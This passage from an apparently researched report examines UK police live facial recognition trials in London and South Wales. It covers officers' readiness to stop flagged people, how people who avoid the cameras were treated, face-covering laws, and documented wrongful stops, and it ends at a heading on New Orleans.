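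Fussey and Murray counted an alert as accepted if anyone set out to stop the person, even if a colleague had rejected the match, so the figure describes the officers as a group and not the judgement of the people at the screen.

### The first rejection

Officers accepted the first seven of the 42 alerts, and only one of those seven was correct. All five Stratford matches were wrong, although officers had accepted some of them immediately. One man stopped there had already had to account for himself to different officers a few minutes earlier because of how he reacted to a metal detector that police had set up to find knives, and he then had to show identification a second time.

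Officers first rejected an alert in the early afternoon of 17 December, during the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. From then on, they rejected 16 of 35 alerts. Some were easy to reject. On 18 December, the software twice matched people of different sexes, and at Romford it matched people of different ethnicities.

Claims that officers heard about the system's accuracy before the first trials may help to explain why they rejected no alerts. Every briefing included a warning that an alert did not establish anyone's identity and that officers must make further checks. But on the day of the first Stratford trial, an officer told them that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". At a briefing in July, another said that the technology was very accurate "despite misinformation". Fussey and Murray heard fewer such claims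 at later trials, and found that the staff who ran the software held more cautious views.

The officers' growing readiness to reject alerts fits this explanation, but the watchlist was also more than four times as large in Soho as at the first Stratford trial, and officers had begun to learn from identity checks that matches could be wrong. With only five alerts at Stratford, nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

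### Acting before the review was over

Officers in the control room often radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave them more time to think and gave colleagues a chance to find the person before he disappeared. The street team could have kept the person in sight and waited for a decision, but they tried to stop the person every time, even when the control room later decided that the match was wrong. Fussey and Murray suggest that the messages should distinguish between instructions to watch someone and instructions to stop them.

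At Romford on 31 January, the coldest day of the winter, officers looked for someone in a black coat with a fur hood but did not find them. The control room kept discussing the images and concluded that the person was probably not on the watchlist. If the officers had found the person quickly, they would have stopped them before the review was finished.

The control room usually had more than one reviewer, which could have provided a useful second opinion. But by 14 February, the Met's practice was to intervene when reviewers disagreed, so a second reviewer could only add stops. That day, two reviewers disagreed about whether a woman matched a watchlist photograph, and they sent her description to officers on the street. The officers lost her, and the reviewers later decided that she was the wrong person.

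The street team's position also shortened the review. At Stratford, officers stood directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a flagged person walked past them within seconds. Posting officers further away would have given the control room more time but increased the risk of losing the person in the crowd. Fussey and Murray argue that the police should accept this risk, because most of the matches they could check were wrong. Their argument is weaker when nearly all alerts are correct, since anyone lost in the crowd is then usually someone the police were looking for.

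Equipment failures made matters worse. Radios in the van failed repeatedly on two of the days, and the tablets that should have shown images to the street teams in Stratford and Soho mostly went unused. On the afternoon of 17 December, a reviewer leaned out of the van to try his radio again. It still did not work, so he ran after the flagged person, who had already crossed almost all of Leicester Square. He had decided almost instantly. The person was not the one on the watchlist. Officers who looked at the images afterwards saw that only the watchlist face had moles and that the eyes were different colours.

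Even when the radios worked, a poor image could make someone hard to find. In Soho the next day, the camera caught a man's face at the very bottom of the frame and none of his clothes. Officers could describe him only as blond and in his twenties. The square was full of Christmas shoppers, and the officers never found him.

Long quiet periods may also encourage officers to accept an alert. At the second Stratford trial, the system's only alert in ten hours matched a woman to someone wanted for serious firearms offences. Officers went from boredom to sudden activity. They accepted the match, lost her in the shopping centre, found her again on its security cameras and learned that she was the wrong person. Fussey and Murray propose measuring whether reviewers accept more alerts after a quiet spell. A single case cannot settle the question, and the seriousness of the offence may have mattered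 as much as the boredom. On the busiest of the six days, officers also stopped five people who had been wrongly matched.

On 14 February, there were sometimes too many alerts. Three came within four minutes, and the control room was still dealing with the first when the second arrived. An officer in the street saw the second alert on a phone and stopped the person, who was not on the watchlist.

### Phones in the street

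For the Romford trials, the Met replaced the tablets with smartphone-sized devices, which worked better. Alerts reached these devices and the control room at the same time. However, the devices did not apply the 0.55 threshold, so they showed a list of possible matches, ranked by score, that included some the main system would have screened out. Officers in the street therefore saw more doubtful matches than the reviewers did, and had less time to consider them.

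The Met intended the phones to help officers recognise the person they were looking for and compare the images with the face of the person in front of them, as a further check on the control room's decision. But officers with phones never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, and they frequently stopped people whom the control room had decided to leave alone. The check therefore added stops instead of preventing them, and acceptance by either the control room or the officers was enough for a stop.

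On 14 February, officers with phones decided five stops. Two of the people stopped were on the watchlist and three were not. The control room's own decisions led to three stops, one of the right person and two of the wrong person. The officers with phones don't seem to have judged faces worse than the reviewers did, though the numbers are far too small to be sure. They added stops that the review would have prevented or was about to prevent.

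### Three people stopped

At 16:31 on 14 February 2019, the software matched a 14-year-old boy in school uniform to someone on the watchlist, with a score of 0.56. Officers with phones acted without waiting for the control room. Fussey watched from close by as five plain-clothes officers surrounded the boy about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street. He was visibly distressed, and a woman in the street shouted at the officers for treating a child this way. The identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. The control room had also decided that the match was wrong, but too late to prevent the stop.

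Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later spoke to the boy's mother and saw video of the stop. She told the researchers that the mother was furious and that the boy now had an entirely negative view of the police. Big Brother Watch opposes LFR and was then involved in a legal challenge to it, but the account of the stop does not depend on the group, because Fussey saw the stop and reviewed the footage.

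Half an hour earlier, officers in Romford had overruled the control room with the opposite result. The software had also scored that match 0.56, and the reviewers in the van had rejected it. A street team with a phone stopped the person anyway, confirmed the match with an identity check and made an arrest. If they had followed the reviewers' decision, the police would have missed someone they were looking for without anyone knowing.

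The third case comes from Soho, on 18 December 2018. Two reviewers were looking at an alert with a score of 0.63, on a screen that would not enlarge the picture. One left the van quickly to catch the person. The discussion inside continued, and the remaining reviewer came to think it was probably not a match because the two faces seemed to differ in age. By then, the officer who had left had stopped the person and confirmed the match, the only one confirmed that day.

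Fussey and Murray warn against taking this as proof that the officer was right to leave. They note that none of that day's other matches proved correct, so officers who acted as hastily all day would often have trusted the software wrongly. Their point is sound, but nobody knows how many of the other eight matches were wrong, because officers rejected six without a check and lost the other two people.

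These cases provide rare evidence of reviewers rejecting correct matches. Fussey and Murray report that officers with phones stopped four people whose matches the control room had discarded, and one of the four was on the watchlist. Their log suggests that for one of the others, the control room was too busy to reach a decision. Including the Soho case, identity checks tested five matches that reviewers had rejected or were leaning towards rejecting, and the reviewers were wrong about two of them. Two in five isn't the error rate for all rejections, because someone in the street had found these five matches convincing, while many of the other rejected matches were plainly wrong. But some of the 16 people whom officers left alone may well have been on the watchlist.

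### What the "presumption to intervene" covers

Fussey and Murray call the pattern a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to stop a flagged person unless something prevented it, whether or not anyone had finished checking the match. In a later essay, *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, they interpret the acceptance of 26 out of 42 matches as deference to the algorithm, and say that reviewers greatly overestimated how credible the matches were.

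Officers' actions, the rule about split opinions and the totals together give strong evidence that officers were ready to stop people. The evidence that they deferred to the software is weaker. An officer may run after someone to avoid losing sight of them, without having particular faith in the software. A reviewer may accept a false match because they are poor at comparing a blurred street image with an old custody photograph. Experiments can separate these causes from deference, but observers in a van in Leicester Square could not.

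Officers in a trial also have reasons to stop people that officers on an ordinary operation lack. They could learn whether the software was right about someone only by checking that person's identity. The Met also wanted to prove to outsiders that the technology was worthwhile, and a rejected alert could not help with that. Fussey and Murray criticise the force for mixing research with policing, mainly because of the implications for public consent, but the mixing may also have affected officers' decisions.

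Each cause calls for a different remedy. Warning reviewers about automation bias would not have prevented the stop of the 14-year-old, because the officers who stopped him never heard the reviewers' decision. The Met could have made two changes without anyone having to get better at recognising faces. It could have prevented that stop by withholding the alert from officers' phones until the control room had accepted it, and it could have changed its rule on split opinions with a sentence in a briefing.

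### The observers in South Wales

South Wales Police began using LFR in May 2017, during the week of the Champions League football final in Cardiff. The Home Office helped to pay for the project on condition that researchers evaluated it, and the force commissioned Cardiff University to do so. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covers deployments up to March 2018. The researchers observed officers for 35 hours across seven deployments, compared with more than 50 hours in London. They could see less of each alert's outcome than was possible in London, because the force often put cameras in several places at once and the observers had to move between them.

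They therefore relied on logbooks in which operators recorded whether they thought each match was correct. The evaluation calls a match a "true positive" if the operator judged it correct, so its figures measure how often officers agreed with the software, not how often either was right. The table covers the original program and the one that replaced it in October 2017, both made by the Japanese company NEC.

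| | Original program | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,710 | 146 |
| Accepted by the operator | 94 (3%) | 38 (26%) |
| Rejected by the operator | 1,962 (72%) | 72 (50%) |
| Outcome unknown | 654 (24%) | 36 (25%) |
| Arrests | 4 | 14 |

Where the outcome is known, the Welsh operators accepted 35 per cent of the replacement program's alerts. Met officers in London, using the same program, accepted 62 per cent. The comparison is loose because the forces had different cameras and watchlists, and South Wales Police had raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59 by early 2018. But a higher threshold should have produced more convincing matches and led the Welsh operators to accept a larger share.

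One likely reason is that the operators had dismissed too many false alerts to think the system infallible. In the week of the Champions League final, it raised 2,632 alerts, and operators found only 78 of them credible. Some of the watchlist photographs, which came from several countries' police forces, showed people squinting, smiling or tilting their heads. The first officers in London, by contrast, had only a handful of alerts and a briefing that praised the software. Experiments in which true matches were rare have found a similar tendency to doubt alerts.

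The share of alerts that operators accepted rose to 46 per cent at the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018. Davies and colleagues credit the new program and the operators' greater familiarity with the system's settings. The rise could also reflect growing trust in the software, since the operators' confidence increased after the change. The researchers did not compare the operators' verdicts with identity checks, which leaves this possibility open. They found that operators were more likely to accept matches with higher scores, and this link seemed to grow stronger as the system improved.

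The evaluation is more favourable than the London report. It concludes that the technology can help police to find suspects, including some they would probably not have found otherwise, but that a force must put in considerable money and effort. It also recommends calling the method "assisted" rather than "automated" facial recognition, because the software only suggested matches and the operators decided. The researchers depended on the force for access, data and funding, while the London team depended on the Met only for access and data. The reports also differ because Davies and colleagues asked what it took to make the system useful to the police, while Fussey and Murray asked whether its use respected people's rights.

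### What the two teams found when they compared notes

The two teams worked separately and compared their findings only after collecting most of their data. Their joint paper, *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2021), helps distinguish behaviour specific to one force from behaviour seen in both.

When London officers disagreed about a match, they always ended up trying to stop the person, whereas officers in South Wales did not. Giving police the software therefore does not inevitably create a presumption to intervene, and a force can leave a doubtful match alone and still make arrests.

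Similarity scores influenced officers in both places. The Welsh operators were told in training to ignore the score and compare the pictures, but they often read the score aloud, especially when it was high. In several London cases, a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. The Welsh operators also learned in training that the screen would show only a person's first score, even though the score could rise as the person came closer to the camera.

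Officers in London seem to have been reasonable in paying attention to the score, which Fussey and Murray recorded for all 17 people stopped in Soho and Romford. The nine people who were wrongly matched scored between 0.55 and 0.60, while six of the eight who were on the watchlist scored 0.61 or higher. A reviewer who ignored the faces and accepted only scores above 0.60 would have been right about 15 of the 17. Such a rule is easy to find after the event in so few cases, and it might have failed on the next 17. Still, the scores suggest that officers' mistakes came more from acting on low scores than from trusting high ones.

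Some officers also used details unrelated to the face, such as the offence the person was wanted for. The South Wales watchlists were colour-coded by how dangerous or urgent a case was, and operators became concerned when they could not find someone from the red list, which marked a serious risk to the public. Similar information affected people's judgements of likeness in the American experiment with the supposed parolee, and here it appeared with the alert.

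One day in Cardiff, the researchers also saw an operator grow frustrated and trust the system less because his van produced few correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests. That distrust could make an operator more careful or lead him to dismiss a correct alert. In another case, an officer used to ordinary CCTV zoomed out to see more of the street, which gave the computer so much to process that it stopped detecting faces.

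Police in Wales had technical problems similar to those in the London trials. In Cardiff, the system sometimes took 90 seconds to report a possible match, by which time the person had gone. Operators described a flagged man without knowing he was on a bicycle, because the camera image did not show it, and the street team could not understand how he had disappeared so quickly. Descriptions of clothing were almost useless when fans wore red rugby shirts. At a boxing match, two alerts came at nearly the same time and there were not enough officers to follow up both.

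Fatigue was more of a concern in Cardiff than in London. Staff worried that long shifts looking at faces on laptop screens in a cramped space would make them "face blind", and at the Champions League final operators were bored and frustrated by a stream of false alerts with low scores. In London, the boredom came from having almost nothing to do. The joint paper suggests that a rare alert encourages action because it relieves the tedium. The observers saw the tedium but inferred its effect on decisions.

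Fussey and colleagues use these observations to make a broader argument about discretion, officers' freedom to choose whom to approach and on what grounds. An officer who recognises a wanted man in the street forms the suspicion herself, whereas with LFR the suspicion starts with the software, and the officer interprets a suggestion based on someone else's watchlist and settings. The software influences officers' decisions without making them, and officers influence its output by choosing the threshold, the place and the names on the list.

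Fussey and colleagues criticise the Court of Appeal's August 2020 ruling against South Wales Police. The court objected to how much freedom officers had in deciding who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went, but Fussey and colleagues say it overlooked the freedom officers have in confirming a match. Their fieldwork supports this criticism. When two reviewers disagreed, the same program and a similar written procedure led to a stop in London but not in Wales.

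### The police response

Fussey and Murray sent a draft of their report to the Met so that the force could correct factual errors and reply. The Met chose not to reply. The two sides had already agreed on the statistics, including how many people officers had stopped and how many of those were the wrong person.

Early in 2020 the Met published its own evaluation of the trials, which it carried out with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The evaluation led to widely reported claims that the technology was 70 per cent effective. Fussey and Murray object that this figure came from sending volunteers past the cameras, and that people confused it with results from real alerts. Using volunteers was a fair way to test how often the software spots someone on a watchlist, but the results don't bear on the observers' findings about officers, because no one had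 to decide whether to stop a volunteer.

Senior officers were more receptive in private. After the second Romford trial, those involved told the researchers that they understood the seriousness of incidents such as the stop of the 14-year-old, and that they needed to change how teams approached people. More than one said the force's culture made it difficult for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to behave in the street.

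Richard Lewis, speaking for South Wales Police, welcomed the force's evaluation and said that it gave a "balanced perspective", according to BBC News' *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'*. The force had acted on some of the researchers' findings during the project. It set out to improve its custody photographs and later redesigned the operators' logbooks, whose gaps had left about a quarter of the outcomes unknown.

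### What has changed since 2019

The Met's threshold is now 0.64, up from 0.55 in the trials. If the force had used 0.64 with the same software in Soho and Romford, it would have received alerts on only three of the people whose matches officers reviewed there, all of them on the watchlist. Officers would not have been alerted to any of the nine people they wrongly stopped, including the 14-year-old, but they would also have missed five of the eight people they were looking for. Newer software may give the same pair of faces a different score, so the exact figures no longer apply, but a higher threshold would have prevented more wrong stops than any improvement in the review.

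The software has almost certainly improved too. The Met's watchlists are now more than six times as long as the longest in the trials, yet by its own count nearly all of its alerts are correct. South Wales Police saw how much difference new software could make when it changed versions in 2017. It later stopped using LFR for a time and brought the cameras back in April 2023, after an independent evaluation found no problem of bias or discrimination, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023).

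At Romford, a Met officer in the street who acted on her own view of the images was bypassing the reviewers, but under the Met's present policy she is supposed to judge the images herself. The policy also sets a "general expectation" of an approach, so the presumption that observers inferred from officers' behaviour is now partly a written rule, although it applies after the review instead of replacing it.

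Recent figures provide little evidence that officers have become more willing to reject false alerts. In the High Court's figures for 2025, officers engaged after eight of 12 false alerts, whereas in the trials they tried to stop at most 18 of 34 people wrongly flagged. Twelve is a small number, and false alerts that pass the stricter threshold are probably harder to spot. The main improvement since 2019 is that officers have far fewer false alerts to judge.

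Some of the more recent independent research did not involve watching officers at work. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) assessed police use of facial recognition with a scorecard and case studies, including the court case about the South Wales trial. Computer Weekly has described a growing body of research on how LFR shapes officers' suspicions, and cites the joint paper, whose fieldwork ended at Romford in February 2019. Most of the alerts officers handled during that fieldwork were wrong or impossible to verify.

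## How police treat people who avoid the cameras or cover their faces

People who don't want LFR cameras to capture their faces can turn back, cross the road or pull up a scarf, and officers nearby may see them do it. During the London trials, the Met's advice to officers on whether this was a reason to stop someone changed from one trial to the next.

The Met classed LFR as overt surveillance, which the government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice bases on the informed consent of the community. Fussey and Murray argue that consent is meaningful only if people know about the cameras and can take another route without penalty. A force that stops people for taking another route penalises them, even if the stop lasts only a few minutes.

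### What officers heard at their briefings

At Stratford in July 2018, officers were told in a briefing that turning round and refusing to walk past the cameras was "not an indicator of suspicion", because people have a right to privacy. The briefing then presented turnarounds as evidence that LFR was working as a "crime disruption strategy". These messages conflict, because turning round disrupts a crime only if the person was going to commit one. Fussey and Murray think the second message allowed officers to treat a refusal as suspicious.

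Before the Soho trials in December, the Met told officers to consider stopping people who seemed to be avoiding the cameras "intentionally", and left them to judge what counted as intentional. The word is a poor guide, because someone who reads the sign, dislikes the idea and walks round the block is avoiding the cameras as intentionally as someone with a warrant out for their arrest.

At Romford, in January and February 2019, the briefings dropped the word and put more weight on discretion. Officers could consider checking the identity of anyone whose avoidance they found suspicious. They also had phones that could photograph a person and compare the picture with the watchlist, and the briefings encouraged officers to use them on people they stopped for avoiding the cameras.

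Avoiding the cameras was easy in some places and hard in others. At Romford, people only had to cross the street, and Leicester Square has several entrances. At Stratford, the shortest detour on foot added 18 minutes, unless people paid to go through the Underground station. On the first morning in Soho, pedestrians walked through the cameras' field of view before they reached the signs, and the van had no markings. At the other trials, people had a few seconds between the sign and the cameras, and nothing showed them where the coverage began or ended.

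### The first day at Romford

Police arrested eight people at the trial on 31 January 2019, but only two because of an alert from the cameras on the van. Two more were suspected shoplifters whom security guards had caught in a nearby shopping centre. An officer from the trial answered the guards' call and checked both faces on his phone, but neither person was on the watchlist.

The other four had avoided the cameras. At about 10:20, a man pulled his hood down to hide his face as he walked past. An officer thought this was suspicious, stopped him and photographed him with a phone. The photo matched someone on the watchlist wanted for a serious offence. Later, two people walked past the information boards and immediately ran down a side street. Officers chased, searched and arrested them for drug offences. Officers also searched someone who had avoided the van, and arrested them for drugs.

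Police gave a £90 fine to a fifth person who avoided the cameras. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, whose colleagues were watching the trial, told the researchers that the man was fined for having a scarf over his mouth and chin. She said officers goaded him until he apparently swore, though she did not hear it herself. The Met's commanding officers reviewed body-worn camera footage and said that he became aggressive and abusive when officers confronted him, and that the fine was the standard response.

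The Register's *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition tech not only crap* repeats the claim that the Met "fined a man for covering his face". This is legally wrong, because the fine was for a public order offence, but the confrontation would not have happened if he had left his face uncovered. One of the researchers watched unreleased media footage, which shows the argument escalating. Fussey and Murray decline to judge the officers' conduct, but ask how far the trial itself created the conflict and whether officers should take that into account when deciding how to respond.

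The footage also shows an officer photographing the man at close range early in the encounter. The officer mentioned the photograph only as he took it, and the man gave no sign of agreeing. The comparison with the watchlist found no match. If the man had walked past the van, the system would have deleted his biometric template at once, but avoiding it led to the photograph and a fine.

The trial ended early, at about 4.30 in the afternoon, because too few officers were left to run it. Fussey and Murray blame the arrests of people who had refused to walk past the cameras, although the other four arrests must have taken officers away too. The Met therefore cut short its search for people on the watchlist to deal with people it had noticed because they avoided the cameras. It arrested three of them for drug offences that would not have justified the operation.

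After the report came out, Duncan Ball, a senior Met officer, told The Register that its tone was "negative and unbalanced" and that the trials had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders. His statement did not mention the people who avoided the cameras.

### Why Soho was different

The Met told the researchers after the Soho trials that officers had not stopped anyone for avoiding the cameras. Carlo disputes this, saying that observers saw police check the identity of a young man who had put his scarf over his face because it was cold, and that the check made him late for work. Fussey and Murray could not settle the matter. They note that the debriefing took place so soon after the trials that some officers' reports may not have reached it.

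Even if Carlo is right, the contrast with Romford is large. Leicester Square in the week before Christmas was far busier than Romford town centre in January, yet police reported four arrests of people avoiding the cameras in Romford and none in Soho. Fussey and Murray take this as a strong sign that officers used their discretion differently in the two places.

Other differences may also have contributed. On the first morning in Soho, the signs were in the wrong place to prompt anyone to turn back. Officers are also more likely to notice someone changing direction in a quiet street than in Leicester Square, where hundreds of people do so. The phones probably mattered most. In Soho, where officers rarely used their tablets, an officer who stopped a man in a scarf could not quickly check whether he was on the watchlist. At Romford, the officer could photograph the man and get an answer on the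 spot, which made a weak suspicion easier to act on.

### How much avoidance reveals

The case of the hooded man shows that wanted people do sometimes hide from the cameras. An officer deciding whether to stop someone would find it more useful to know what share of the people who hide are wanted. As with alerts, that share depends heavily on how few people in the crowd are wanted.

In the invented deployment used earlier, 25 of the 100,000 people who walk past are on the watchlist. Suppose one in five of those 25 avoids the cameras, compared with one in a hundred of the others. If officers stopped everyone who avoided the cameras, they would stop 5 people on the watchlist and about 1,000 others. They would find about one wanted person in every 200 stops, even though wanted people were 20 times as likely to avoid the cameras.

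For half of the stops to find a wanted person, wanted people would have to be about 4,000 times as likely as others to avoid the cameras. If one in five wanted people avoided them, no more than five of the other 99,975 passers-by could do the same.

Nobody seems to have measured the real rates, but several things must have increased the number of innocent people avoiding the cameras at Romford. Some people object to the technology, and Big Brother Watch was handing out leaflets against it near the van. It was also the coldest day of the winter, so officers could infer almost nothing from a scarf over the mouth.

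Wanted people may be good at avoiding the cameras without officers noticing. After the second Stratford trial produced only one alert, some officers blamed the publicity, and one complained that by the afternoon "everyone in the neighbourhood knew about the trial". If the officers were right, wanted people were staying away, and people who turn round in full view of the police may be less likely to be wanted.

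Some kinds of avoidance are more suspicious than others. People who dislike surveillance may cross the road or raise a collar, but they rarely run down a side street. The two people who ran at Romford gave officers a better reason for interest than the man in the scarf did, and officers could have responded to them the same way if the sign had announced a knife search instead. An instruction that leaves everything to discretion does not help officers make this distinction.

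The calculation also changes if officers are looking for any offence, not only for people on the watchlist. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 passers-by are carrying drugs or a weapon, or are wanted for something minor. If the same one in five avoids the cameras, 400 of about 1,380 people avoiding the cameras, or 29 per cent, have committed some offence. If they avoid the cameras only twice as often as other people, the figure drops to 4 per cent. The drug arrests at Romford are weak evidence that avoidance is a good sign of guilt, because police who search enough people in a town centre will find drugs on some of them. Suspicion based on avoidance is also vague, and UK law generally requires reasonable suspicion of something in particular before a compulsory search.

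The Romford cases can't fill the gap. Of the five people whose cases Fussey and Murray describe, one was on the watchlist, three had drugs and one had done nothing that police knew of before they stopped him. One in five is a much higher rate than one in 200, but four of these people are on record because police arrested them, and the fifth, who was fined, because the press filmed him. Someone who showed a driving licence and walked on would have been much less likely to be recorded. Fussey and Murray count four "interventions and arrests" at Romford, which leaves out even the man who was fined.

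### Two meanings of the same act

Part of the trouble in 2019 came from running the trials as both an experiment and a police operation. People have a right to walk away from medical or psychological research, and researchers may not punish them for it, but an officer looking for violent offenders saw walking away differently. The London Police Ethics Panel, an advisory body, had argued in 2018 that the ethical rules for research should apply to the trials so far as they resembled field research.

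LFR is now a regular operation, so the argument from research ethics no longer applies in the same way, but the argument from privacy still holds. Fixed cameras strengthen it because people who live or work nearby may pass them several times a day. The Met's plans for the West End include Oxford Street, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. If a shop worker there takes the back streets every morning to avoid the cameras, an officer could learn very little from seeing her do it.

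Phones that can check a face are also returning. The Metropolitan Police have announced a six-month trial of officer-initiated recognition, which they call "operator initiated", for a small number of trained users in frontline policing and custody. An officer with one of these phones could again photograph someone who had walked round a camera van. The College of Policing's guidance on LFR does not cover these searches, so that person's treatment will depend on the separate rules for the mobile device and on whether the officer had grounds for the stop.

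### Powers to remove a face covering

Police in England and Wales cannot normally make people uncover their faces for live facial recognition. The College of Policing's guidance, as it stood in May 2024, told forces that they have no power to require someone to remove clothing simply because the person is passing the cameras. The guidance covers this under freedom of religion, since some people cover their faces for religious reasons. Officers may still ask, though a passer-by may not realise they can refuse. Officers should use the standard police decision-making model to think through the request.

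The exception is an order under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. In the area it covers, officers can direct people to take off face coverings, and can seize a covering if they reasonably believe that someone is wearing it wholly or mainly to conceal their identity. A scarf worn for warmth does not meet that test, but the officer has to judge why someone is wearing it, which is hard to tell on a cold day.

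Ministers thought it was too easy to evade police orders to remove a face covering. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 public order offences factsheet* describes people who obeyed an officer, moved to another area and put the covering back on. The Act therefore makes it an offence to conceal one's identity in certain areas around protests, and this has been in force since 29 June 2026 (Byline Times, 2026). In these areas, wearing a mask can be a crime even if no officer has asked the person to take it off.

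According to the campaign group Liberty, an officer of the rank of inspector or above can designate a public place for up to 24 hours. The officer must reasonably believe that a protest is taking place or may take place there, that it has involved or is likely to involve offences, and that the designation would help to prevent or limit them. Giving facial recognition cameras a clear view is not one of the grounds. Police must take all reasonable steps to tell people about the designation.

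During a Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Strasburger objected that people could commit the offence without knowing it. The government replied that police would have to give written notice of the offence, the place and the period. People could still miss the notice, since the London trials showed how easily people walk past a sign in a crowd.

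People who cover their faces for health or religious reasons have a defence. In the Commons committee, the Conservative MP Jack Rankin proposed limiting it to those who had notified a police station in writing or, where that was impractical, told an officer in the area (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate*, 2025). His amendment addressed the difficulty that an officer can't tell from a surgical mask whether its wearer is ill, but it would have required someone with a weak immune system to notify the police before attending a demonstration.

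The new offence matters for LFR because the Met has begun to use the cameras around protests. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* describes the force's plan to put cameras in Camden, north London, in May 2026 to look for people it thought might endanger the public at a rally called Unite the Kingdom. The offence was not yet in force then. If police now designated an area that contained LFR cameras, a protester there who covered her face to avoid them could be committing a crime. She could still lawfully avoid them by going another way, but that might mean leaving the protest.

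In April 2026, the High Court found that the Met's live facial recognition policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. This was the main case on the Met's cameras, but the court did not have to consider their use alongside the offence of concealing identity at protests, which began two months later. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) had already pointed to possible conflicts between the offence and the rights to expression and assembly.

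### Offering another way round

British Transport Police, the force for the railways, began testing LFR at large London stations in February 2026. Its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) requires the commander on the spot to tell officers before each deployment that they have no power to make anyone cooperate in having their image captured, and that reasonable routes around the cameras are available. The force also tells passengers that taking part is voluntary. When the trial reached the Underground in August, the force published a map of the other routes through Victoria station, which appears in TechRadar's *London Underground is trialing live face scanning from today*.

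This is a clear improvement on the Stratford briefing, which began with a similar message and then undercut it. But an officer who accepts that people are free to avoid the cameras may still think it odd when someone does. A briefing could therefore tell officers not to stop anyone for taking another route or covering their face, unless something else about the person gives them grounds.

The policy does not define a "reasonable" alternative route in minutes, and a passenger with a train to catch may not have time for even a short detour. The force puts its notices immediately before the cameras, which gives people little time to choose. Blind passengers may not know they have a choice. The force has considered making announcements for them, but worries that people would think the cameras covered the whole station, so it will decide with each station's operator.

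Wanted people can use the other routes too, as TechRadar points out. Between February and July the force scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and received one alert, which was false. Some of the people it wanted may have read the signs and taken another route. The force also says it deliberately began with a limited watchlist, so perhaps hardly anyone on it came through the stations. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the cameras do not record who went another way.

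The force told Biometric Update that officers made other arrests during the deployments, including for theft, assault and carrying a weapon, and found people wanted by the courts and other forces. None of these arrests came directly from an alert, and neither did six of the eight at Romford. The force did not explain what first drew officers' attention to the people they arrested. If it recorded the reason for every stop near the cameras, including those that led to nothing, it could show whether officers were leaving alone people who chose another route. Such records would also supply the figure missing for Romford, the number of people stopped for avoiding the cameras who turned out to have done nothing wrong.

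## Documented wrongful stops and arrests after a facial recognition match

Most of what the public knows about individual wrongful stops comes from people who sued the police, complained, or spoke to journalists and campaigners. Their accounts include details missing from police totals, such as what officers could have checked and what they did instead.

Officers wrongly stopped one man and arrested another at live facial recognition (LFR) deployments in London. The other cases, in England and Florida, began with retrospective searches. Investigators in those cases had far longer than the few seconds an LFR operator gets, so a rushed review cannot explain the errors.

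### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with the youth support group Street Fathers. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the software had matched him to a watchlist image of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

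A reviewer was unlikely to catch this mistake by looking at the two brothers' faces. The Met has since raised its threshold, which might have prevented Thompson's stop, though a brother's face could easily score above the new threshold too.

There was better evidence of who Thompson was. He had a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and the police already held information that explained the match. *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed*, a post about the judgment on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, quotes the judges as saying that Thompson's brother was on bail for a suspected offence of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson himself. Police had therefore stopped the alleged victim because he looked like the suspect. The file on that offence presumably named Thompson, but an officer in the street with a photograph on a handset would not have had it to hand.

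Officers had some reason not to accept a picture on a phone. A wanted man might well claim to be someone else, and the man officers stopped in Stratford in 2025 produced a false passport. Checking the Police National Computer was a sensible next step, and it cleared Thompson without an arrest. The threat of arrest is harder to defend, because it left him to disprove the match and meant that refusing a request could lead to his arrest.

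Thompson says the experience left him distressed, angry and afraid of being wrongly identified again. The High Court dismissed the claim he and Silkie Carlo brought, but its ruling concerned the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, more than six months after the stop.

### The roofer and the watchlist

Big Brother Watch reports that police arrested a roofer at a live facial recognition deployment, held him for 24 hours and took him to court before he cleared his name. According to a headline from The Sun that the group reproduces, he was 59 and the cameras confused him with a man who stole £300 of IKEA furniture. In a later statement, Big Brother Watch places him in Harlesden, north-west London. The group does not give the police's explanation.

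The error may have been in the watchlist rather than the facial recognition match. If the software confused the roofer with another man, the reviewer, the arresting officers, the custody staff and whoever sent him to court all missed it. So many failures in a row are possible but unlikely, especially since police take fingerprints in custody, and these usually expose a mistaken identity within hours.

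Alternatively, the roofer's own photograph may have been on the watchlist because someone had wrongly linked him to the theft. An investigator could have misidentified him from shop footage, or the thief could have given the roofer's name. The alert would then have been correct, the reviewer would have been right to accept it, and his documents would have confirmed that he was the man on the list. Everyone between the alert and the arrest is there to check whether the passer-by is the listed person, not whether the listed person committed the offence.

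Big Brother Watch seems to have suspected a mistaken watchlist entry, because it called on the police to say how many innocent people they had put on watchlists. Without a police account, either explanation could be right. If the entry was a mistake, the case would not contradict the Met's claim that no false alert has led to an arrest, because police count an alert as true if the person is on the watchlist.

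### Alerts sent straight to phones in New Orleans

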